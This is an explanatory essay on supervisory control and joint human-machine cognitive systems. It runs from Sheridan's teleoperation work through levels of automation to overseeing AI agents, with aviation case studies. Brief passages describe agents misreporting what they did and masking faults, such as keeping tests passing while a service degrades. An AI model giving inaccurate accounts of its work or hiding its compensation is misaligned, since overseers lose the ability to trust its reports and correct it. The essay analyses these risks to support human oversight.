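# Supervisory control where people and machines both make decisions

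## What is supervisory control, and what is a cognitive system?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it work and steps in when needed, instead of operating it directly. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, and so do the operators of nuclear power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots. What they control, whether a flight or a reactor, is called the process. Engineers and psychologists have studied supervisory control since the 1960s, mostly within human factors, the discipline that fits machines and work to people. Cognitive systems engineering, which took shape in the early 1980s, studies the person and the machine as one system that has to cope with a complicated world.

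### From remote arms to supervisors

Supervisory control came out of remote manipulation. Around 1945, an engineer named Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States developed mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed "hot cell". The operator moved a master arm, and a slave arm inside the cell copied the movement. Electrical links and closed-circuit television soon let the operator sit any distance away.

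A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth sees every movement of a lunar arm late and has to move a little, stop, wait for the picture and move again. Feeding the arm's contact forces back to the operator's hand makes control even harder, because the hand reacts to a push that is already over, and the arm can become unstable. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan describes a solution that he and his colleague Ferrell published in 1967. They gave the distant machine its own computer and sensors, so that the operator could send an instruction and the machine could carry it out itself. The delay then fell between instructions and reports, where it did much less harm. The method also helped when there was no delay, since a machine that is about to drop something may have to react faster than a distant person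 can.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the main theorist of supervisory control, which takes its name from the management of staff. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history that ends in 1985, compares a person directing a remote robot to a supervisor directing a human subordinate. The supervisor gives goals and constraints, and the subordinate works out the movements and reports back.

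The control diagrams in Sheridan (1984), *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, show two loops. In the lower loop, a computer repeatedly reads the state of the process and acts on it without the person. The upper loop runs from the person through the computer and back, and carries commands and summaries. Turning a valve by hand involves only one loop, so it is not supervisory control. Sheridan also excluded the advisory programs of his day, such as those for medical diagnosis, because they answered a user's questions but controlled no process. He expected engineers to add such advisers to control rooms, and compared them to an organisation's policy or research staff and the controlling computer to its command staff.

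### Five functions, and a pilot

Sheridan's supervisor has five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn, though his lists vary a little. The 1984 report lists six because it separates watching the machine from noticing that it has failed or finished, and *Automation*, a short later essay, makes "diagnosing" a separate step. Researchers have since revised the list for people who oversee coding agents. A light aircraft with a simple autopilot that only holds a heading and an altitude is enough to show all five functions.

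Before using the autopilot, the pilot plans the route, the cruising height, and which parts of the flight to hand over. To decide what to hand over, the pilot needs a working idea of what the autopilot does and where it does badly, such as in rough air.

Teaching means giving the machine its instructions. In this example, the pilot does it in a few seconds by setting a heading of 270 degrees and an altitude of 8,000 feet and pressing a button. Teaching can also take much more work. In the late 1970s, an operator in Sheridan's laboratory could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut by guiding it to the nut, recording the position and a half turn, and then adding a test. The test had the arm pull gently and keep turning if it met more than a set resistance, which meant the nut was still on the bolt. The operator saved the routine under a name and could reuse it for the next nut.

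Once the autopilot is on, it compares the measured altitude with the target of 8,000 feet many times a minute and moves the elevator to correct any difference. The pilot monitors, checking the instruments every so often to see whether the aircraft is where it should be and whether the autopilot is still engaged.

Then a thunderstorm appears ahead. The pilot can intervene by switching the autopilot off and flying by hand or, far more commonly, by setting a new heading and letting the autopilot make the turn. Setting a new heading is an example of the inner loop of Sheridan's scheme, which runs from intervening back to teaching. This loop is also needed when nothing has failed. The autopilot will hold 270 degrees past the destination if nobody gives it another instruction, so someone has to notice when a task is over, even if it has gone perfectly.

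Learning mostly happens afterwards. The pilot may have noticed that the autopilot overshoots its target altitude after a steep climb, and will plan a gentler climb next time. This outer loop, from learning back to planning, can take days or a whole career, while the inner loop takes seconds.

Most of the time, though, the pilot in this example is monitoring, and nothing happens. In 1983 the US National Research Council described supervisory jobs as carrying great responsibility and leaving little to do. Sheridan's 1984 report, by contrast, describes the machines at the lower level as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots". The two descriptions probably fit different processes. A robotic arm on the seabed meets a new task every few minutes, while a power station may run steadily for weeks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge listed the supervisor's position in the steady case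 among her ironies of automation. As *The ironies of human factors* (2024) puts it, the automatic controller is there because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, yet the operator's remaining task is to check that it does the job properly.

### What counts as a cognitive system

The autopilot in the example follows one rule and cannot assess whether 8,000 feet is a good height. By the mid-1980s engineers were building programs that could make such assessments, at least in narrow fields. David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, wanted a term that covered both these programs and the people who used them. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he defined a cognitive system as one that is goal-directed and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to monitor, plan and modify its actions in pursuit of its goals. People are the obvious example. Woods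 added that a cognitive system is both data-driven and concept-driven: incoming data prompt it to act, and its expectations guide what it looks for and how it interprets what it finds.

The definition depends on the word "knowledge", which is hard to define when the knower may be a computer. In a 1984 report, Sheridan had already tried to define it. Operator and computer each have an internal model, a representation of the process and its surroundings, and Sheridan measured the knowledge in a model by how much it narrows the possibilities. Suppose a process can be in any of sixteen states. A model that gives every state the same probability has an uncertainty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and holds no knowledge. A model that gives one state a probability of 1 has no uncertainty, so it holds 4 bits of knowledge. A model that gives one state a probability of a half, and two others a quarter each,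 has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so it holds 2.5 bits of knowledge.

Sheridan remarked that people and machines can act with certainty and be wrong, so he added a second quantity, calibration, which is how well the probabilities in one model match the facts or those in another model. On his proposed measures, the mismatch becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to a state that the reference allows. He thought this sensible because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Both comparisons matter to a supervisor. If the autopilot's altimeter has the wrong pressure setting, the autopilot will hold the wrong height very precisely, and the pilot's best chance of noticing the error is a difference between the autopilot's model and their own.

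Twenty years later, Woods and the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel offered a broader definition in their book on joint cognitive systems. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008) reports that they define a cognitive system as one that can change what it does in the light of experience, in pursuit of "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy here means disorder, and an anti-entropic end is to maintain some order that would otherwise decay, such as a level flight path or a solvent company. The new definition drops planning and self-knowledge, and describes what the system does without specifying what goes on inside it. They left this open deliberately, because Hollnagel had argued since the 1970s against the psychology that describes people as processors of information, and a definition built on inner representations would have reintroduced it.

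An ordinary thermostat shows how much the definitions differ. It does not meet Woods's 1985 definition because, although it has a goal of sorts and responds to data, it has no knowledge of itself and does not plan. The 2005 definition is harder to apply. The thermostat keeps a room warm despite the cold outside, but it responds to the thousandth cold night exactly as it did to the first, so it hardly modifies its behaviour on the basis of experience, unless a single temperature reading counts as experience. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up would meet this definition. Elsewhere in the same book, Hollnagel and Woods use a looser phrase, which Sanderson (2017) quotes in *Understanding Cognitive Work*: "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior". Even the ordinary thermostat seems to fit that phrase, though Sanderson's gloss, that the system could be a human or an intelligent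 device of some kind, suggests a stricter requirement.

Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a 2011 handbook entry, concludes from the broad definition that most living organisms and some machines are cognitive systems, and that organisations are too, since they can control what they do. The broad definition is useful because it lets an analyst study a hospital ward and a control room with the same tools. The narrow definition is more helpful to someone who has to supervise a machine, because it separates the heading-and-altitude autopilot from a machine that assesses a situation and plans a response. A supervisor can predict what the autopilot will do from its settings, but to predict what the other machine will do, the supervisor needs some idea of how it has assessed the situation.

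### The joint cognitive system

Woods's article also introduces what he calls a third type of cognitive system, which combines the human and the artificial in a single integrated system. This joint cognitive system is the basic unit of analysis in cognitive systems engineering. The analyst is more concerned with how well the person and machine perform together than with the quality of either alone. Woods held that the joint system should do better than either part could by itself, and he warned that a badly matched pair can do worse than the machine would have done unaided.

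Control engineers had reached a similar view in the 1960s, when McRuer and his colleagues were fitting equations to how people steered vehicles. Sheridan recounts that they found operators adapt to whatever they control. For example, a pilot makes larger and earlier corrections in a sluggish aircraft than in a responsive one. The person and machine together therefore behave in much the same way whichever machine is used, so it made more sense to model the combination than the person alone.

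The definition of a joint cognitive system has broadened since 1985. Sanderson reports Hollnagel and Woods's definition, in which it is one cognitive system plus at least one other, or plus an object or a rule that it uses in its work. Baxter explains that a person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while two people, or a person with a tool, form a joint one. Read literally, this includes a carpenter with a hammer. In practice, researchers keep to cases where the tool is hard to operate or partly unpredictable, or where events run at their own pace whatever the user does. Flying meets the last condition even with the simplest autopilot.

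The boundary of a joint system depends on what the analyst wants to know. A study of altitude errors can treat the pilot and autopilot as the whole system, but a study of near-collisions would also have to include the air traffic controller and perhaps the other aircraft. Hollnagel and Woods use "co-agency" to mean that the person and machine inside the boundary produce the result together. They prefer the word to "interaction", which suggests two separate parties exchanging signals.

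Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods also distinguish two ways a tool can stand between a person and the process. The tool may extend the operator's body and amplify what the operator can do, as Goertz's arms did. Or it may act as an interpreter and carry all communication between operator and process, so that the operator knows the process mainly as the machine presents it. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for the first. They suspected that more sophisticated computers would make the second more likely and leave people with a shallow understanding that depended on the display.

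### Levels and stages of automation

Neither idea settles how much of the work the machine should do. The best-known answer is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Many jobs on the seabed are different every time, and no robot at the time could do them unaided. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to get some of the benefit of automation without waiting for such robots.

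At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to execute. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it. If an inattentive supervisor doesn't respond, the computer therefore takes no action at level 5 but carries out its choice at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person hears about it afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

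Woods and Hollnagel later stated a law of cooperative systems, which Bade quotes: "It's not cooperation, if either you do it all or I do it all." By this test, neither end of the scale is cooperation, and the levels that matter to a supervisor lie between them.

A single number also describes real equipment poorly. The light aircraft's autopilot moves the elevator without asking permission or reporting each movement, which puts it at about level 8, but the same cockpit is at level 1 for choosing the altitude. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A designer can set a different level for each stage. The autopilot then has a high level for action and a very low one for decision.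 An airliner's collision-avoidance system has nearly the opposite profile. It tracks nearby aircraft, works out which are a threat and recommends a climb or a descent, but in most cockpits the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand.

The four-stage model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this choice mattered because automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. In the two cockpit examples, the pilot with the autopilot no longer steers but checks that the aircraft keeps to the height the pilot chose. The pilot with the collision warning still steers, and has a few seconds to act on a machine's judgement.

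## What changes when the machine makes decisions of its own?

A collision-avoidance system assesses a situation that its designers defined in advance. By the early 1980s, engineers were trying to automate much less clearly defined judgements, such as diagnosing a patient's illness or a fault in a power station. The founders of cognitive systems engineering asked how this would affect the people who worked with such machines, starting from the effects that ordinary automation had already had.

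### The argument for joint systems

Woods observed that automation changed the skills operators needed, from the perception and movement of manual control to monitoring, planning and managing faults. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, saw the same shift in nuclear power stations. According to *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (Flach, 2017), Rasmussen still expected people to stay in the control room because an automatic system would eventually meet a situation its designers had not anticipated, and someone would have to diagnose it and perhaps make up a new rule on the spot. *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* (Hollnagel and Lind, 1982) gives a similar reason. A typical power plant has several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, and nobody can predict every way they might malfunction, so the operator is left with the tasks the engineers could not automate.

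If the remaining work is mostly mental, designers have to analyse it as mental work. Hollnagel and Woods (1983), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, contrasted this with the usual studies of people and machines, which dealt mainly with physical and physiological matters. They noted that operators use a model of the machine they work with. The machine also has an "image" of its operator, which is usually a set of assumptions built in by the designer. Hollnagel and Lind gave the examples of a guitar, designed for a right-handed player with five fingers on each hand, and a traffic light, designed for drivers who can tell colours apart and follow a rule. A machine that helps control a very complex process needs a richer image, of a person who forms plans and interprets what the machine does. Hollnagel and Lind thought that few machines of their day had one.

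Rasmussen warned that designers must predict which decision strategy an operator will choose, and that a wrong prediction may leave the operator worse off than with the old equipment.

The argument so far would apply even to a very good instrument panel, which makes no decisions of its own. In the definition that Flach quotes, Hollnagel and Woods called machines "potentially if not actually" cognitive systems. By 1985 Woods went further. He argued that programs using rules of thumb had made it possible to automate many more decisions, so people were now working alongside a second, artificial cognitive system. How well the work went would therefore depend on how the person and the machine were coupled.

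To illustrate bad coupling between person and machine, Woods imagined a computer consultant whose builders care only that its answers are usually correct. The user starts a session and enters the data the machine requests, and the machine offers a solution for the user to accept or override. Woods pointed out that this makes the person an interface between the machine and the world. The machine controls the conversation, and the person, who can only say yes or no, may end up responsible for decisions without any real power to change them. When users ignored such advice, designers tended to blame them. Two designers even suggested that a medical program should let doctors enter the facts they considered important, whether or not the program used them. Woods thought that users' reluctance very often came from the coupling.

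He also quoted an account of integrated-circuit design in which a program lays out the chip without letting the engineer intervene. The program leaves only five wires unconnected, so it does very well by the proportion of wires connected. But the engineer has to fix those five without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem.

The consultant was hypothetical, so Woods also cited studies, including one of a steel rolling mill, in which performance suffered when the machine controlled the interaction. He also drew on Alty and Coombs, who watched experts advise computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the user's. In the better sessions, adviser and user worked out together which facts mattered.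 These advisers were human, so applying the findings to machines relies on an analogy, though a reasonable one. Models that treat person and machine as two decision-makers in series gave more formal support to his warning about badly matched pairs.

Woods still thought an automated decision system was a viable answer when the problem was a dangerous environment. In other cases he preferred machines that point out problems with the user's own plan, such as a side effect, and he wanted the human problem-solver to be in charge, with the machine assisting.

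### One cooling system, three generations

Hollnagel and Lind divide every control problem into three parts: a process, the disturbances that act on it, and a controller that reads the process and adjusts it to reach a goal. They add that an analyst has to identify the goal to say where the process ends and the controller begins. An invented example shows how these parts shift as the machine does more. A chemical plant has to keep a tank at 40 degrees. Water carries heat from the tank to a heat exchanger, where river water takes it away. Silt from the river is slowly clogging the exchanger.

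In the oldest version of the plant, a fixed controller compares the tank's temperature with the target every second and adjusts a valve until the two agree. As the silt builds up, the controller opens the valve from its usual 50 per cent to 70 and then 95, and the temperature stays at 40. The tank begins to warm only when the valve is fully open. The thermometer, controller, valve and tank form one loop. The operator closes a second, slower loop by reading the instruments and then changing the target or using other equipment. The controller has no model of the exchanger, so the operator has to work out why the valve is so far open.

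The plant then buys an expert system, a program that stores specialists' rules for diagnosing faults. The controller still moves the valve. When the operator notices the valve at 95 per cent, he or she starts a session and enters the flow rate, pump pressure and river temperature at the program's prompts. The program returns a score of 0.6 for a clogged exchanger, 0.3 for a failing pump and 0.1 for a faulty valve, and recommends switching to the standby exchanger. This new loop between the plant and the program passes through the operator in both directions, so it works only while the operator is present.

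The operator has more to decide than the scores suggest. Woods warned that programs of this kind usually calculated numbers that could only rank the possibilities, yet displayed them as if they were measurements. The operator can therefore tell that the program ranks a clogged exchanger above a failing pump, but not that it is twice as likely. Even with sound probabilities, the operator would still have to weigh the consequences of each fault. If a pump failure would ruin the batch within an hour and a clogged exchanger would take days, the operator may be right to check the pump first.

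In the newest version, the operator tells an agent on Friday evening to keep the tank between 38 and 42 degrees until Monday, using as little electricity as possible and without stopping production. The agent reads the instruments and the maintenance log and concludes that silt is the likely cause. It slows production by a tenth overnight, switches to the standby exchanger on Saturday morning, checks that the temperature has settled, and writes a report.

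There are now three control loops. The controller moves the valve every second. Over minutes or hours, the agent monitors the plant, revises its plan and changes the settings of the controller and other equipment. In older plants, this middle loop ran through the operator. The operator now sets goals and limits and reads the reports, perhaps twice a day.

| | Fixed controller | Expert system | Agent |
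|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal? | The operator, who sets the target | The operator, though the program's authors chose which faults it considers | The operator sets the overall goal and limits; the agent sets intermediate goals |
| Who assesses the situation? | The operator | The program, from data the operator supplies, and then the operator | The agent, and the operator as far as reports and instruments allow |
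| Who acts? | The controller on the valve, the operator on everything else | The controller on the valve; the operator carries out or rejects the advice | The agent, through the controller and other equipment; the operator can stop or redirect it |

The operator said not to stop production but may never have considered whether slowing it, as the machine did, was acceptable. This question could not arise with the fixed controller, because it could only move the valve.

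### What an agent adds

The agent interprets the situation for itself, and its interpretation can be wrong even when every instrument is right. Suppose the pump was failing all along, but the agent concluded that the silt was the cause, even though the thermometer, the valve position and the log were all accurate. A fixed controller can receive a false reading, but it can't make this kind of mistake because it doesn't form explanations of what is happening in the plant.

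When a machine chooses how to reach a goal, its supervisor has a wider range of behavior to oversee. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, examine agents built on foundation models, which developers train on vast datasets and can adapt to many tasks. The best-known foundation models are the large language models behind current agents. Their possible outputs are so numerous, and depend so much on the circumstances, that it is hard to define in advance which human interventions a system will need. An engineer could write instructions for every position of the cooling valve, but not for every plan that would keep a tank between 38 and 42 degrees.

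Such systems also behave differently from one run to the next. If the operator gave the same instructions the following Friday, with the plant in the same state, the agent might start by switching exchangers and leave production alone. Tsamados and colleagues point out that an operator who does not know what behaviour to expect will have trouble recognising an anomaly. The provider may also update the model or the software around it while the system is in use. What a pilot learns about an autopilot can stay useful for years, but an agent's supervisor may have to learn its behaviour again after each update.

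Finally, an agent can ask questions and report on its own work, sometimes wrongly. It can ask on Friday night whether it may slow production, which would clear up the ambiguity in its instructions. It can also report, without any intention to deceive, that it has switched exchangers when the command failed. Tsamados and colleagues note that foundation models sometimes present invented information as fact and are poor at recognising what they cannot do. An agent that does not recognise its limits has no reason to ask for help. They also mention a US defence research programme that aimed to have machines communicate their strategies, how complete their training was for a task, and how likely they were to succeed.

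Tsamados and colleagues drew these points from existing literature, mostly on defence, and did not measure them in operators at work. They also describe the models of 2023 and early 2024, so what they say about particular weaknesses may be out of date. Their point that variable behaviour makes anomalies harder to spot depends much less on when they wrote.

### Is this a change in kind?

There is a good case that the change is only one of degree. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale already included a computer that decides, acts and then chooses what to tell the person. In the four-stage model, the cooling agent has a high level of automation at every stage. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on supervisory control, describes the operator as working "through the medium of a talented assistant". The operator has to estimate the state of the system before deciding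 whether the assistant needs help. This description applies about equally well to a clever autopilot and an agent.

Autopilots already act without a person in the loop, and expert systems already assess situations and propose responses. The cooling plant's agent is new because it does both, so it adjusts the valve before anyone has reviewed its assessment. Levels and stages of automation can describe this arrangement, but not whether the supervisor could have predicted what the machine would do.

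Hollnagel and Lind offer a stricter test, which a thermostat fails because it cannot modify its own rules. They wanted control systems whose responses to inputs nobody could fully prescribe in advance, and which adjusted their behavior using what they learned about themselves from others' reactions. The cooling agent passes the first part, since nobody wrote a rule that pairs a clogged exchanger with slower production. Whether it passes the second is less clear. If the operator objects on Saturday, the agent can change its plan and explain why, but the underlying trained model may stay the same until the next update, so the answer depends on whether a revised plan counts as a modified rule. The first part probably matters more to a supervisor, because a manual cannot fully predict what a machine that passes it will do.

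Tsamados and colleagues go further and argue that supervision itself is the wrong model. They describe supervisory control as negative, meaning that a person steps in to correct the system when something goes wrong. They prefer positive control, in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout and a group of human and artificial agents produces control together. One reason they give is that foundation models have become both more automated and more dependent on people, who have to prompt them regularly and verify what they produce. In the cooling plant, the agent might ask the operator to inspect the exchanger, and the operator might take over setting the production rate for a night, but neither division of work would be permanent.

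Tsamados and colleagues describe supervision more narrowly than Sheridan does. His supervisor also plans, teaches and learns, functions they list themselves, so his older account already included much of what they call positive control. They are more convincing when they say that roles need to change during the work, which a fixed allocation of tasks handles badly. But treating an operator and an agent as a team does not help much if the operator cannot tell what the agent will do next, and they regard a shared understanding of tasks and limits as arguably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet. They also acknowledge that researchers studying human-machine teams have focused more on performance than on human control.

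### Tools or teammates?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to calling computers agents or teammates. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), he writes that any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)" and that the word "agent" has elevated computers to be like humans. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of ideas about human-AI collaboration, traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to augment people. Their positions were closer than those descriptions suggest, since Licklider expected people to set the goals and evaluate the results while computers did the routine work, as quoted in Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025).

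Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor for practical as well as philosophical reasons. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he describes a rescue robot designed to send its operator text messages about what it was "seeing", when a photograph would have been faster and more informative. He thinks the metaphor encourages this kind of mistake because it leads designers to imitate people and neglect what computers do better. He also thinks it obscures responsibility, since computers are neither legally nor morally accountable. He approves of the US Air Force's decision to call its drones "remotely piloted", which makes it clear who is responsible for them.

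The tool view still allows high automation. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that good designs can combine high human control with high automation, whereas on a single scale of automation levels, more of one means less of the other. For the cooling plant, he would probably prefer a panel to a conversation with the agent. The panel would show the limits and the equipment in use, and the operator could easily reverse actions.

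Margaryan objects to the idea that people and machines collaborate. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, and that collaboration requires parties of similar status, which people and machines are not. However, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. The survey is evidence of what executives think, but it cannot settle whether they are right. The piece endorses the comparison with a coworker but warns that fluent, confident agents may lead people to relax their judgement when they most need it.

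Critics of the tool view say it conflates two claims. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports that they distinguish "entities as teammates of humans" from "entities as human teammates". A machine can cooperate with people on a shared problem without resembling a person. In correspondence with Shneiderman, Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, agreed that AI systems have no agency. But he argued that, unlike a hammer, they change what their users believe they know and blur who deserves credit for the result, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency.

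The joint-system view avoids much of this dispute because it describes functions. Hollnagel and Lind defined the control problem independently of whether a person, a computer or both made the decisions. They wanted machines that could use knowledge about themselves, but called this a practical necessity and disclaimed any philosophical implications. Di Gravio, Patriarca and colleagues (2022) apply the same approach to the safety of industrial robots that work beside people, and locate cognition in the whole work system. An analyst can therefore write that the cooling agent assesses the situation without claiming that it understands anything. This argument works better for the later definition of a cognitive system than for the 1983 one, which referred to symbol manipulation and knowledge and so made claims about what happens inside the system.

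Describing people and machines in the same terms can encourage treating people as mechanical parts of a work system, a habit that Hollnagel and Dekker criticise in *The ironies of human factors*. A table that lists the operator and the agent side by side carries this risk. It also shows only who acts, and the operator may still have to answer for what the agent did.

Shneiderman is persuasive about responsibility and the rescue robot, but his examples help less with the cooling plant at the weekend. A surgeon guides the da Vinci surgical robot from a console throughout an operation, and a financial trader reads a Bloomberg terminal before deciding what to buy, so in both cases a person stands between the machine's output and its effect. NASA's Mars rovers are a closer match because they avoid obstacles by themselves, hundreds of millions of miles away. But dozens of people at the Jet Propulsion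 Laboratory operate the rovers' systems, while the managers of a plant that hands its cooling to an agent on a Friday evening probably hope to need only one operator.

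## Why must the operator supervise the agent as well as the process?

The operator of the cooling plant checks the tank's thermometer on Saturday afternoon. It reads 40 degrees, the middle of the range the operator set on Friday. The operator cannot tell from that reading alone whether the plant is in good order or whether the agent running it has understood the situation.

### Four states behind one reading

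The process may be sound or disturbed, and the agent may be sound or mistaken. A sound agent has assessed the situation correctly and is pursuing what the operator wants. Each of the four combinations needs a different response.

| | Agent sound | Agent mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Process sound | Nothing is wrong. Leave both alone. | The exchanger is clean, but the agent has diagnosed silt and slowed production for no reason. Correct the agent. |
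| Process disturbed | Silt is building up and the agent is allowing for it. Clean the exchanger and leave the agent alone. | The pump is failing, but the agent blames silt and has switched exchangers. Repair the pump and correct the agent. |

The thermometer can read 40 degrees in all four cases, at least for a while. Even with a failing pump and a wrong diagnosis, slower production may reduce the heat enough to keep the tank in range.

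An operator learns little from a normal temperature reading, as some invented figures show. Suppose something is wrong with the plant on 10 per cent of days and the agent is mistaken on 5 per cent, independently. The chance that all is well is then 85.5 per cent before the operator looks at any instrument. Suppose also that the temperature stays in range 100 per cent of the time when all is well, 95 per cent when a sound agent is handling a disturbance, 90 per cent when a mistaken agent is running a sound plant, and 50 per cent when both are in trouble. A normal reading then raises the chance that all is well to only 86.5 per cent.

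An abnormal reading is more informative, but it still doesn't show whether the plant or the agent is at fault. On the same figures, there is about a 40 per cent chance that only the plant is at fault, 38 per cent that only the agent is, and 21 per cent that both are. An operator who always blamed the plant and trusted the agent would be wrong more often than right. These figures assume that plant and agent faults are independent, which is probably optimistic, since an agent is more likely to make mistakes when the plant is behaving oddly.

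The right-hand column of the table matters much less with a fixed controller, because it makes no diagnosis. To tell the two columns apart, the operator needs evidence of the agent's diagnosis, its goal and how much room it has left to correct for trouble. The operator may also need evidence about the plant that does not come through the agent, such as the sound of the pump.

### Compensating until the limit

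Automatic control is meant to keep some quantity steady despite disturbances, so a controller that works well also removes the most obvious sign of a disturbance. This effect is called masking, and it gets worse as the controller compensates better. The cooling plant's fixed controller masked the effect of the silt until the valve could open no further. An operator who watches the valve can see such a problem growing from early on, rather than learning of it from the thermometer when there is no margin left.

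On 19 February 1985, masking contributed to an accident that nearly destroyed China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board. The plane was approaching California on autopilot at 41,000 feet, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses flight recorder data to trace what followed almost second by second.

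In light turbulence, an automatic system reduced the thrust of all four engines and then increased it again. The outermost engine on the right did not recover with the others, and about ninety seconds later it stopped producing thrust. With two engines working on the left and one on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not control the rudder. It could use only the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, so it turned the control wheel left, and further left as the aircraft slowed.

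| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | wings level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For more than a minute the wheel moved steadily while the bank hardly changed. The heading drifted only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. According to the NTSB, the wheel and the falling airspeed were the only signs in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and did not regularly check its position.

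He was watching the airspeed, which had dropped from about 250 knots to 225. The autopilot was making this worse, because it held the left wing down without using any rudder, which made the aircraft slip sideways and added drag. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster by hand. The aircraft fell about 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds and rolled over. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. The dive tore away large parts of the horizontal tail and seriously injured two people, but the crew landed safely at San Francisco.

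The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control", but it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The timeline supports both judgements. Until about 10:14, the captain had little warning because the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude would have looked close to normal. Masking does not explain why he missed the later signs, because for the last fifty seconds that instrument showed a growing bank to the right, directly beside the airspeed indicator he was watching.

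He also had a way to avoid the problem. The Boeing training manual told pilots who lost an engine with the autopilot on to add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. In this procedure, the wheel's position shows pilots how much correction the autopilot is applying.

During the dive the crew made the opposite mistake and blamed equipment that was working. Both pilots thought their attitude instruments had failed, and the flight engineer thought the other three engines had stopped. The investigators found that the instruments had probably been correct throughout and the three engines had kept running.

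The 747 accident shows that a machine can hide a fault without intelligence, as long as it compensates for the fault and a person watches the result. It cannot show how often a modern AI agent would hide a fault, because the autopilot followed fixed rules and did not interpret anything. I expect an agent with more ways to compensate to hide a fault for longer.

The captain at least had the control wheel in front of him, but the cooling agent's effort might be spread over the valve, the production rate and the choice of exchanger. A coding agent might deal with an unreliable outside service by making the program retry requests, so the tests keep passing while the service gets worse. Unlike the autopilot, either agent could report how much it was compensating if its designers or supervisor asked for that.

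### Modes and goals the pilots did not know about

An agent can also follow its instructions exactly while the operator thinks it is doing something else. Airline pilots ran into this problem in the 1980s with the flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a programmed route. Pilots type a sequence of heights, speeds and positions into it, or dial in a single target on a separate panel. The computer's mode determines which of these targets it follows, and how. The mode can change without a command from the pilot, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target height or its speed moves outside a safe range.

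Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report two studies of pilots using this system on the Boeing 737-300. In the first, they sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe in detail times when the system had surprised them and modes they did not understand. The 135 pilots who replied had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours.

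The mode that controls climbs and descents along a programmed path caused the most trouble. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not follow how the computer worked out the path, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. The most common involved a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If that rate takes the airspeed too far from its target, the computer switches modes, and the rate can change dramatically.

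One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did, but forgot to change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots had found the reason and started down, they were well past that point. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. The computer had been working from the old altitude, and nothing in the account suggests a fault in the aircraft.

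Another 54 reports were about entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and pilots had to enter the same restriction differently on each. They often had this problem when they were short of time, and it sometimes contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude restriction.

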